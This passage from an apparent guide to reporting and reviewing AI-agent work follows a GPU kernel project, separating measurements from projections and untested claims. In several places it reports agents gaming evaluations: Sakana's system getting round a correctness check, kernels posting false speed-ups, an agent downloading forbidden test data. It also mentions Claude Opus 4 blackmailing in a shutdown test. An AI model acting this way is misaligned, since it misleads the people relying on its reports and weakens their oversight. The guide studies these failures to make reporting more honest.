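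Calculated figures need a source too. No single run produced the mean of 33 or its interval, so the team should save the script that calculated them and list the five runs it used. For the projected speed-up of 2.1, the report should cite the performance model and its inputs.

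## Stating what was not tested

The kernel team can trace the projected 2.1-fold speed-up to a performance model and its inputs, but nobody has timed a kernel on a GPU. A vague phrase such as "not yet fully validated" could describe any of five situations, and each one supports a different sentence:

| State | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Never run | "Nobody has timed these kernels on a GPU, so their speed is unknown." |
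| Run only on a substitute | "In the emulator, 36 of the 40 kernels match the reference. Nobody has compared their output on a GPU." |
| Run on the target, with an invalid measurement | "We withdrew the GPU timing of 2 October because the timer missed part of the work. We have no valid figure yet." |
| Measured alone, but not as part of a larger system | "Kernel 17 takes 0.40 ms by itself on the named GPU. Nobody has timed the program that calls it." |
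| Tested, with no failure seen | "None of 60 emulator runs crashed, so the crash rate there is probably below 5%." |

The sentences that mention GPU timings are for a later stage, when the team has a GPU.

Each claim has its own test state, rather than one state covering the whole project. Nobody has tested the kernels' speed yet, the team has checked their output only on a substitute, and it has tested for crashes in the emulator and seen none.

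### What a substitute can show

An emulator can miss clashes between threads, but it can expose a wrong formula or a read past the end of an array, and either fault would matter on a GPU too.

A kernel's running time in an emulator depends on the CPU and the emulator's code, so it doesn't indicate how fast the kernel would run on a GPU. Speed on a GPU depends largely on how well thousands of threads share its memory and arithmetic units, so the kernel that finishes first in the emulator could finish last on the GPU. Some simulators predict GPU timings, but they calculate these timings rather than measure them on a GPU.

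A speed-up on one GPU can be a poor guide to the speed-up on another. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of model-written kernels, compared the speed of correct kernels with that of the built-in operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library commonly used as a baseline. The median ratio of a kernel's best speed-up to its worst across GPUs was 2.15, and the largest was 21.4. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on its L20. A report therefore needs to name the GPU for each speed-up, whether measured or projected.

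Agent performance varies between platforms too. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms. An agent called AutoKernel, running the model GLM-5.0, solved 87% on Nvidia hardware but 25% on Iluvatar CoreX. A success rate from one platform can therefore be badly wrong for another. Because AutoKernel wrote new kernels for each platform, the drop doesn't show what happens when somebody moves a finished kernel.

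Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved at least 83% of the operations on every platform, but its correct kernels were slower on average than the operations they replaced on at least two platforms. On one anonymous platform they averaged 0.18 times the original speed, and on Nvidia 0.86 times. Testing only for correctness would not have revealed these slowdowns.

### Why a projection is a calculation

A simple performance model uses the hardware's limits. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest possible running time for each task in a benchmark of Nvidia GPU kernels:

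minimum time = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

A GPU can move data while it calculates, so a kernel takes at least as long as the slower of the two. In one example, a kernel has to move about 126 MB on a B200, a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second. That takes at least 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 ms, so the kernel can't finish in less than 0.06 ms.

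To turn a limit into a projection, somebody has to assume how close the kernel will get to it. Suppose one of the team's kernels needs at least 0.30 ms to move its data, and the code it replaces has a published time of 0.84 ms on the same GPU. The projected speed-up then depends on how much of the memory bandwidth the kernel uses:

| Assumed share of bandwidth | Projected time | Projected speed-up |
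|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.40 ms | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.60 ms | 1.4 |
| 36% | 0.83 ms | 1.0 |

The same kernel could be twice as fast as the old code or no faster, and only a run on the GPU would show which. If the team projects every kernel this way, its report should use a sentence like "A performance model projects a 2.1-fold speed-up on the named GPU, assuming that the kernels use 75% of its memory bandwidth. Nobody has timed them." The report should repeat the assumption and the word "projects" wherever the number appears. The range from 1.0 to 2.1 comes from three guesses and no data, so it isn't a confidence interval.

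Even without a GPU, the team can use the limit to rule out a projection. In this example, the largest possible speed-up is 0.84/0.30 = 2.8, so the team could reject a projected fourfold speed-up, but it couldn't confirm a 2.1-fold speed-up from the limit alone.

In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* (2026), an account of a GPU programming contest, the AI agent Twinkle labelled a projection well. The best program that Twinkle describes as fully valid took 29.9 ms. Twinkle estimated that several unfinished improvements could bring this down to 15 to 20 ms, and called the estimate "a target, not a measured result".

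### Invalid timings on real GPUs

The same account describes a much faster entry that took 1.2 ms on a real B200 and briefly led the contest's public ranking. Its output was correct and passed every check, but none of the computation the contest was meant to measure ran during the timed interval. The entry is no longer in the ranking. Twinkle calls it "about seven times faster" than the runner-up, although the two times in the account give a ratio of 5.9.

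The Japanese company Sakana AI made a similar mistake when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system uses language models to turn PyTorch code into GPU kernels, then improves the kernels over many rounds. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x". Unlike the kernel team, Sakana had timed its kernels on real GPUs.

Outsiders couldn't verify the claimed gains, and one example turned out to be three times slower. Sakana later admitted, in a statement quoted in Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code and, in a number of cases, avoided the correctness check. The company apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper. A Nikkei Asia headline reproduced in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says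 its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* gives the chief executive's new estimate, based on preliminary results, as "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would be a 1.1-fold to 2-fold speed-up.

Sakana then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions. Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents it as a fix for loopholes in existing benchmarks. The paper of the same title (2025) gives examples of kernels that passed the checks in KernelBench, an older benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

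Researchers still use the original kernels for comparisons. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own agents with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct, reviewed its code, and moved on to the next if it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch. They didn't run the kernels, so the comparison depends on Sakana's own timings. They disclose this, along with differences in software versions and timing methods.

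A timing can be invalid even when nobody cheats. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) covers 19 experiments in which the researchers found ten measurement errors of their own. Each error led to a confident but wrong conclusion. One check returned "100% cheated" although it had tested nothing. Two of the errors hid real results, so a suspiciously poor number is worth rechecking too. The researchers caught four of the errors by running the whole test on a hand-written kernel they knew was good, a precaution the kernel team could easily copy.

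Whether a measurement is valid can depend on the claim it is used to support. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) found that the best of seven models, GPT-5.5, achieved an average speed-up of 1.43 under KernelBench's standard rules but only 0.88 under stricter rules, which added hidden test inputs and let PyTorch use TF32, a less precise number format that modern GPUs process faster. The 1.43 may be a fair comparison for someone who can't accept the lower precision, but it is misleading for anyone who already uses TF32, because they would probably lose speed by switching to the new kernels. In addition, 28% of GPT-5.5's kernels increased peak memory use.

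### Speeds that the hardware can't reach

SOL-ExecBench uses the calculated minimum time to catch some invalid measurements. Its score is

score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

where *T* is the kernel's measured time, *B* is the time of an already optimised baseline, and *L* is the limit. A kernel that only equals the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50) = 0.67. A reported time of 40 would give 50/(−10 + 50) = 1.25, which should be impossible. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the submission and the calculation of the limit.

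That inspection matters because the limit can be wrong. The calculation uses the size of the data and ignores the values, so a kernel that legitimately exploits repeated values could run faster than the limit. The limit also can't expose a false time that is physically possible, such as a reading of 60 microseconds when the true time is 90.

Lin and colleagues therefore also use checks during the run and a language model that reads the submitted code. These flagged 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploiting the test. The model made some of those decisions, so the 14.5% is partly its judgement and not a count of proven cheating.

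### Kernels that work alone

A valid timing of one kernel does not show how that kernel behaves in a full program. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five agents write replacements for parts of 11 AI models, which ranged from language models to image generators. The replaced parts ranged from single operations to whole layers. A replacement counted as a winner if its output was correct and it was on average at least as fast as the kernels used in production software.

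The researchers tested each layer twice, first with standard production code for the smaller parts inside it, then with the same agent's own winning replacements for those parts. Of 71 layers and similar large modules that won the first test, 26 (37%) gave incorrect results in the second, although each smaller part had passed its own test.

The risk varied a lot between agents. Of the 18 winners from OpenAI's Codex, 13 failed (72%), compared with 13 of 53 (25%) from the other four agents combined. Testing the parts together during development helped. When the agents wrote the larger modules on top of smaller ones that were already fixed in place, they produced 80 correct winners, compared with the 45 that had survived the second test.

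Oliaro and colleagues then put the agents' winning kernels into the full models. Only 22 of 110 deployments ran correctly without changes. Of the kernel removals whose cause they could identify, 86% were due to conflicts with the compilation software or crashes on input sizes that the isolated tests had never produced. Other sets of kernels passed every isolated check but corrupted the model's output.

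Four of the agents had averaged speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6 on isolated modules. After the researchers removed the kernels that broke the models, the best average for full models was 1.25. The removed kernels could no longer contribute any speed, and even a sound kernel affects only part of a program's running time. If a share *f* of the time goes to code that becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

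Suppose the kernel team's 2.1-fold projection were exactly right, and the old kernels took 30% of the program's time. The whole program would run only 1/(0.7 + 0.3/2.1) = 1.19 times as fast, and the manager would probably be disappointed.

Isolated tests also gave a misleading ranking of two agents, Claude Code and KDA. Both run the same Claude model, but KDA uses a different harness that adds planning and review. Claude Code did at least as well as KDA on individual modules, but KDA scored about three times as high on full models. The full-model score combines speed, correctness and the share of models that work. All 11 models worked with KDA's remaining kernels, compared with six for Claude Code.

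These results come from one type of GPU running at a fixed clock speed, and the researchers caution that rankings may differ on other GPUs. The 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how many of the team's kernels would fail, but it is a good reason not to claim that the 36 matching kernels work together without testing that.

### Kernels left out of a speed-up

An average speed-up can also leave out the kernels that failed. *KernelGenBench* averages each agent's speed-up over only the operations that the agent solved. This is reasonable because a kernel with wrong output has no useful speed, but it means that each agent's average covers a different set of tasks.

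AutoKernel with the model Qwen3.5-27b had the highest average on Nvidia hardware, 1.02, but solved only 47% of 210 operations. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.78 and solved 87%. AutoKernel's average may be higher because it wrote faster code, or because it failed on the operations that are hardest to speed up. Zang and colleagues warn readers not to rank agents by these averages. A writer can compare the agents fairly by using only the operations that both solved, and should report how many each one failed.

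The kernel team faces the same choice. Suppose the projected speed-up of 2.1 is the geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) for the 36 matching kernels. The other four can't ship, so their old code stays in place, with a speed-up of 1. The geometric mean over all 40 would be 2.1^0.9, or 1.95. Either figure is acceptable if the report gives the number of kernels it covers.

### Sixty runs without a crash

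Suppose the team runs the matching kernels 60 times in the emulator, with new random inputs each time, and no run crashes. The true crash rate could still be 1%, because at that rate there would be a 55% chance of seeing no crash in 60 runs.

The team can, however, work out how high the rate could plausibly be. If each run has a probability *p* of crashing, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

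1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 runs, it gives 3/60 = 5%, and the exact value is 4.9%. The table gives exact bounds for other numbers of runs:

| Runs without a crash | Highest plausible crash rate (95% confidence) |
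|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row describes the GPU, where the kernel was never run. With zero runs, the probability of seeing no crashes is (1 − *p*)^0, which equals 1 for every crash rate *p*, so even a kernel that crashes every time would be consistent with the data. "No crashes on a GPU" and "no crashes in 60 emulator runs" are both true of this project, but only the emulator runs put an upper limit on a crash rate.

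The emulator runs offer some reassurance about the GPU, because they would probably have exposed some faults common to both. But the team can't quantify that reassurance without knowing how often kernels that run cleanly in the emulator crash on a GPU.

The bound also depends on the inputs. An emulator that runs threads in a fixed order normally does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Sixty runs on one input would then count as a single run, and would rule out only crash rates above 95%. If real users supply larger or stranger inputs than the random ones, the 5% bound doesn't apply to those inputs. Even where it applies, 5% may be too high to accept. A program that runs 1,000 times a day could crash 50 times a day without exceeding it.

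### An entry for each untested matter

A useful entry has five parts: what nobody has tested, why, which claim depends on it, what test would settle it, and what that test would cost. The kernel team could write three:

| Not tested | Why | Claim that depends on it | Test that would settle it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on the named GPU | The machine has no GPU | "2.1 times faster" | Time the 36 matching kernels and the code they replace, with repeats | One day of an engineer's time and eight hours on a rented GPU |
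| Output on the named GPU | The machine has no GPU | "36 kernels work" | Repeat the comparison with the same inputs and tolerance | One more hour on the rented GPU |
| All 36 kernels inside the program that will call them | The program needs a GPU | "The program will run faster" | Run recorded requests with the old and new kernels, then compare outputs and total time | Three days of an engineer's time |

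The time and money the test would take are probably the most useful part for the manager, who may not know that a day on a rented GPU would be enough to replace the projection with a measurement. If she still decides to ship without the test, she at least knows how much time and money that saves.

The reason something was not tested helps readers judge whether the gap is likely to be closed soon. Zang and colleagues ran most of their agents only once per task because repetition is expensive, and their study cost about $20,000 in model fees even so. They therefore treat differences of less than five percentage points with caution. One of their checks for cheating ran only on Nvidia hardware because the other platforms had no equivalent tool, and more money alone might not fix that. Oliaro and colleagues scored agents on only 11 of the 47 models in their benchmark because a single agent could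 use up to 2,500 hours on those 11.

The list of things an evaluation did not test is endless. Nobody has run the kernels on every GPU, with every driver version or at every room temperature. A report that listed all of this would be unreadable, and an important gap, such as an untested GPU, would be lost among dozens of trivial entries.

A report should list an untested condition only if one of its claims depends on it. For each claim, the writer should work out which conditions would make it false and list the ones that no test has covered. A team that claims a speed-up on one named GPU can leave out other GPUs, but if it claims a speed-up "on modern GPUs", it needs to list the ones it hasn't tried or narrow the claim.

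Almost any claim also depends on conditions that hardly ever fail, such as nobody having sabotaged the compiler. Writers have to judge which untested conditions to list, and evidence from similar projects helps. The failures in FastKernels are common enough to justify an entry on running the kernels together, but no comparable evidence supports an entry on sabotage.

A writer could exploit the rule by claiming very little. A report that claimed only that the kernels compile would need no entry about their speed or output on a GPU, and the manager might ship them without learning that nobody had run them on one. To prevent this, the rule has to treat a recommendation as a claim. "Ready to ship" depends on the kernels working on the customers' GPUs, so a report that recommends shipping has to list the GPU test as not done.

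## Writing and reviewing the final report

A recommendation to ship depends on several claims at once, and they are easier to compare in a table than in prose. For the kernel project, the table could look like this:

| Claim | Kind of statement | Evidence | Conditions | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 delivered kernels compile | Deterministic check | Compiler output for commit 7c1e40a | Compiler 12.4, named GPU as target | A rerun that ends in an error |
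| 36 of the 40 match the reference | Deterministic check | Emulator results for the same commit | Emulator 3.1 on a CPU, listed inputs, stated tolerance | A rerun with a different count |
| Agents wrote 32 of the 36, and the engineer rewrote 4 | Collaboration provenance | File history and the engineer's log | Covers edits, and hints only if she logged them | A file version or log entry that names a different author |
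| A judge rated 30 of the 40 ready | Model judgement | Stored verdicts of model B-4 | One call per kernel; in an earlier test the judge approved 10 of 25 unready kernels | A stored verdict that differs; for actual readiness, an expert who disagrees |
| Without help, the agents average 33 matching kernels per run | Measured result | Result files of five runs, and the script that averaged them | Same 40 kernels, harness 2.1, 95% interval 30.5 to 35.5 | More runs with an average well outside the interval |
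| The 36 would run 2.1 times as fast as the old code | Projection from an untested assumption | Performance model and its inputs | 75% of the named GPU's memory bandwidth | A timing on that GPU |
| Nobody has run the kernels on a GPU | Unmeasured limitation | A trace with no GPU run | Affects speed, output and use in the full program | A GPU run in the trace |

The evidence column should name a file or record that a reviewer can open, not an agent's message. If the writer can't think of anything to put in the last column that would overturn a claim such as "the code is high quality", the claim is too vague to check.

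The conditions column helps readers judge how broadly each result applies. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to describe the context of their measurements well enough for readers to make that judgment. The results may not apply very broadly. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

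### The corrected summary

The engineer's manager originally received eleven words: "36 of 40 kernels work, 2.1 times faster, built by agents". An accurate version takes about a hundred:

> In an emulator, 36 of the 40 kernels match the reference on the inputs tried, but nobody has run any of them on a GPU. Agents wrote 32 of the 36, and the engineer rewrote the other 4 after the agents' versions failed. A performance model projects that the 36 would run 2.1 times as fast as the old code if they use 75% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. The only reviewer so far is a language model, which rated 30 of the 40 ready for use. Testing speed and output on a rented GPU would take an engineer one day.

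Each change prevents a specific error:

| Original | Corrected | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| "work" | "match the reference on the inputs tried", in an emulator | The manager assumes that the kernels run correctly on customers' machines |
| "2.1 times faster" | "A performance model projects", with its assumption | The company promises a speed-up that nobody has measured |
| "built by agents" | Agents wrote 32 and the engineer rewrote 4 | The plan for the next batch allows too little of an engineer's time for repairs |
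| No mention of a review | The only reviewer is a language model | The manager assumes that a person has approved the code |
| No mention of a GPU | Nobody has run the kernels on one, and a test would take a day | The manager ships without knowing how cheaply she could find out more |

The new summary leaves out two rows of the claim table. One is the compilation result, which adds little for the 36 kernels because a kernel has to compile before it can match the reference. The other is the average of 33, which matters for planning the next batch but not for deciding whether to ship this one.

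### Rules for the summary

A sentence that combines different kinds of statement should mark each one. A reader of "36 kernels match the reference and run 2.1 times faster" will take both claims as results, although the speedup is a projection. Ordinary words are enough to mark the difference, as in saying that kernels "match in the emulator", that a judge "rated" them, and that a performance model "projects" their speed.

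A headline should be no stronger than the weakest claim it depends on. "Ready to ship" requires correct output on the customers' GPUs, acceptable speed there, and kernels that work together inside the program. Nobody has tested any of these, so even with forty clean compilations, the strongest headline the team can defend is something like "ready for testing on a GPU". The judge's unreliable ratings don't weaken a headline that doesn't depend on them.

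When a headline depends on several claims, the least likely claim sets only an upper limit on the headline's probability. If a headline needs three claims to be true, with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60%, it can't be more likely than 60%. If the claims are independent, its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%.

If the headline depends on something that was not tested, the report should say so beside the headline, in the same sentence if possible, because people quote headlines without the paragraphs below them. In a test by Anthropic in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless he dropped his plan to shut it down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail and had tried repeatedly. To keep the caveat with the result, the kernel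 summary gives the figure of 36 and mentions the missing GPU test in the same opening sentence.

### The reviewer's procedure

A reviewer with an afternoon can't check every statement in a long report. This order of work makes good use of the time:

1. **Pick the claims that would change a decision.** For each claim, ask what the manager would do differently if it were false. If fewer than 36 kernels matched, she might not ship, but if the compiler were version 12.3, she would probably not care. Make this list before looking at any evidence.
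2. **Trace each one to its artefact.** Open the file and check that it describes the same version, run and quantity as the claim. The number 36 appears in the kernel project with three different meanings.
3. **Rerun the cheap checks.** Use a clean copy of the named commit and the published command. Repairing a file path is fine, but any change to the method turns the rerun into a different experiment.
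4. **Record what you could not resolve.** State what stopped you, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to discover it again.

ReAgent, the system in *Beyond the Text*, follows a similar procedure on agent-written papers. It reads and reruns the code, and labels each claim it can test as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. An example in *Beyond the Text* shows why "blocked" needs its own category. One agent reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent's rerun reached only 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so part of the pipeline couldn't run and the lower score didn't contradict the claim.

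Shortcuts in a rerun can also lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reviewing the same papers, replaced one paper's official evaluation with a simpler one to save computing time, and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the paper's improvement. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got exactly the reported figure.

The record for the kernel project might look like this:

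| Claim | What the reviewer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 match the reference | Reran `make compare` on commit 7c1e40a | Matched |
| Agents wrote 32 of the 36 | Compared the file history with the engineer's log | Matched, but spoken hints would leave no record |
| 2.1-fold speed-up | Reran the performance model with the same inputs | Calculation matched; actual speed blocked, because there is no GPU |
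| 30 of 40 rated ready | Counted the stored verdicts | Count matched; readiness unresolved until an expert reads the code |
| Average of 33 without help | Recalculated it from the five result files | Arithmetic matched; the reviewer didn't repeat the runs |

In a report with hundreds of claims, the reviewer can also check a random sample of the remaining claims. If a sample of 30 contains no false claims, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of false claims among the rest. The claims from step 1 can't be used for this estimate because the reviewer didn't choose them at random.

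### Agents that search the trace

Reviewers spend most of their time finding evidence, which an agent can help with. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of the result, the agents' conversations and the running report after every query, and tracks the code in version control. A separate audit agent can read these records but can't change them.

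To test it, they used three research systems that had each built a program to classify variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, a rival called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop. They took 50 claims from each final report and falsified 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. Each falsification changed a number or sample size, inflated an effect, deleted a limitation, or described a validation that never took place. An auditor then marked every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

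OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 as the auditor when it had DiscoveryAgent's trace as evidence. A score of 1 would mean that it flagged every false claim and no true ones. Its scores were lower with the traces from Kosmos and the coding agent. When it had only the reports, its scores fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

Those last three figures exaggerate how badly the auditor did. Only "misrepresented" counted as catching a false claim, so an auditor that had no evidence and sensibly answered "uncertain" got no credit. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67. The result still supports the main point that a model can't find most false claims by reading the report alone.

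Anyone designing a record can learn from the errors that auditors missed. The falsified Kosmos report gave the coverage of one type of data as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary file only pointed to another file that contained the number. The falsified version of the coding agent's report omitted a warning that the same data had been used to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

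Half of the claims in this test were false, which makes the auditor's flags look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary report. Suppose an auditor catches 24 of 25 false claims and wrongly flags 1 of 25 true ones, for an F1 score of 0.96. In a report where 4 of 100 claims are false, it would flag about 4 false claims and 4 true ones, and a person would have to check all eight.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to review an agent-written paper that contained 36 planted errors. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 of them, and the four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. The abstract's claim that audit agents help scientists find "14x more valid errors" is based on this comparison.

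The ratio is fragile because the second group found only one planted error in total. If they had found two, the ratio would be 7. That group also wasn't allowed to use any AI tools, so the experiment can't separate the value of DiscoveryAgent's records from the value of having an AI assistant. Members of the first group still missed about nine-tenths of the errors on average. Even if no two of the four members found the same error, the group as a whole missed at least 22 of the 36. The researchers had removed the easy errors beforehand, but an hour with an audit agent is not enough to certify a paper.

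The audit agent found one serious problem that nobody had planted. During a protein task, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with stricter controls.

### Mismatches and missing records

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how well a whole report is supported. It defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim presented as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. In one case, an agent had to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but its first version replaced the model entirely. Reporting that version's score as the effect of adding corrections would be claim drift. Updating the description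 to match the code would avoid it.

Their system, XCIENTIST, links each claim to its evidence during the work. They compared it with three other research systems on three tasks, using

audit claim drift rate = (mismatched claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked.

The name is unfortunate, because the rate counts claims that nobody could verify as well as confirmed mismatches. Wang and colleagues publish the two counts separately, and together with a second, wider search by GPT-6 Astra they give a clearer picture. These are the totals over all three tasks:

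| System | Claims checked | Mismatched | Unverifiable | Later supported | Later mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 22 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 39 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 46 | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 28 | 16 |

The last two columns show what happened to the unverifiable claims. A claim can count more than once if it needs several kinds of support.

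Pooled in this way, the drift rate is 8.0% for XCIENTIST and 51.4% for EvoScientist. The difference came from missing evidence. The first audit confirmed mismatches in less than 1% of claims for both, but a reader could easily conclude from the pooled rates that EvoScientist makes six times as many false claims.

The second search found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable claims. It also found mismatches in 34 of the 172 from the other three systems and 1 of the 26 from XCIENTIST, so poor records had evidently hidden some real errors. People then reviewed 20 selected claims and changed six of the audit's verdicts, all to "supported".

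XCIENTIST's developers ran this comparison themselves, and each system made different claims, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Their method of counting mismatches and missing evidence separately is still worth copying.

### Rerunning code is not enough

*Beyond the Text* tested ReAgent on 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. A reliable check was impossible for 92 of them, usually because a dataset or trained model was missing. The researchers audited the other 96 by hand, with Claude models suggesting possible problems, and used the results to grade ReAgent.

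Reruns reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the 96 papers. But 8 of those 33 had a problem that the rerun didn't reveal, such as code that used a different method from the one in the paper. A reviewer who only reran the experiments would have approved all 33. The other 63 include papers whose reruns were blocked, so they can't all be counted as false.

ReAgent caught seven of the eight hidden problems. It was right about both the code and the rerun for 70.8% of the repositories, compared with 35.4% for Codex using the same model. Its code check is still too unreliable to use alone. It caught 23 of the 28 repositories with a problem, but also flagged 16 of the 68 without one. It was therefore right about the code for 78% of the repositories, compared with 71% for a tool that never flagged anything.

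For the kernel team, such tools are best for deciding where a person should look first. In reports with many decimal figures, the number checker from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose certifications were right 92% of the time, can further shorten the list of items to check.

### Objections to labelling

If the writer doesn't organise the evidence, a reviewer has to look for it later, as the second search of the unverifiable claims shows. For nearly half of the AutoSOTA repositories, it was too late by then. Keeping all these records takes time, and a small team writing a throwaway script is probably right to doubt that anyone will read them. For a report that somebody will use to decide how to spend money, the extra work is small, because the harness can save most of the files automatically and the claim table needs only the claims that affect a decision, which here took seven rows.

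A label can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. "Deterministic check: passed" sounds solid even if the test checked nothing, and "measured result" sounds precise even if there were only two runs. The labels describe the kind of evidence, not its strength, and a hurried reader may miss the difference. It is therefore safer to keep the labels in the table, next to the conditions, and to use plain verbs in the summary.

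Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A writer can label every sentence correctly and still leave out the run that failed. Staufer and colleagues warn that even a rigorous evaluation offers little insight if the writer reports it selectively. The tools above start from the claims in the report, so they miss any experiment the report omits. A reviewer should therefore also start from the harness's list of runs and check what happened to each one.

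Some statements don't fit a single kind. Examples are the projected speed-up and the corrected estimate that about 27 of the 40 kernels are ready, which combines a judge's verdicts with an expert's labels. A new label for every combination would make the system unusable, so it's better to split the statement if possible and otherwise label it by the part most likely to be wrong. The estimate of 27 would then be labelled a corrected model judgement, with a plausible range of about 16 to 38.

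The most serious objection is that readers may skip the caveats. We know of no experiment that tests whether readers of agent reports notice such labels or make better decisions because of them, although a systematic search might find one. The nearest evidence comes from health information. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials in which 2,140 people in the United States saw one of several versions of an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. Those told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than those who saw no label.

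Readers responded to a prominent label, but the effect was small. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader without a label trusted the information more than about 60% of readers with one did. The result may not carry over to agent reports, because a label for quality is more direct than a label for the kind of evidence.

Writers also have a reason to leave labels out, because a writer who honestly labels a claim "low" will lose trust that a competitor who prints no label will keep. Optional labels would therefore penalise careful writers. A customer or publisher can avoid this by requiring the claim table from everyone.

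A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that recruited 2,099 people and compared eight versions of a summary about a fictitious tinnitus drug, each describing the uncertainty differently. Researchers could run a similar trial with the two kernel summaries and ask each reader whether to ship and how fast the kernels run on a GPU. If 60% of readers would ship after the original summary and 40% after the corrected one, about 100 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
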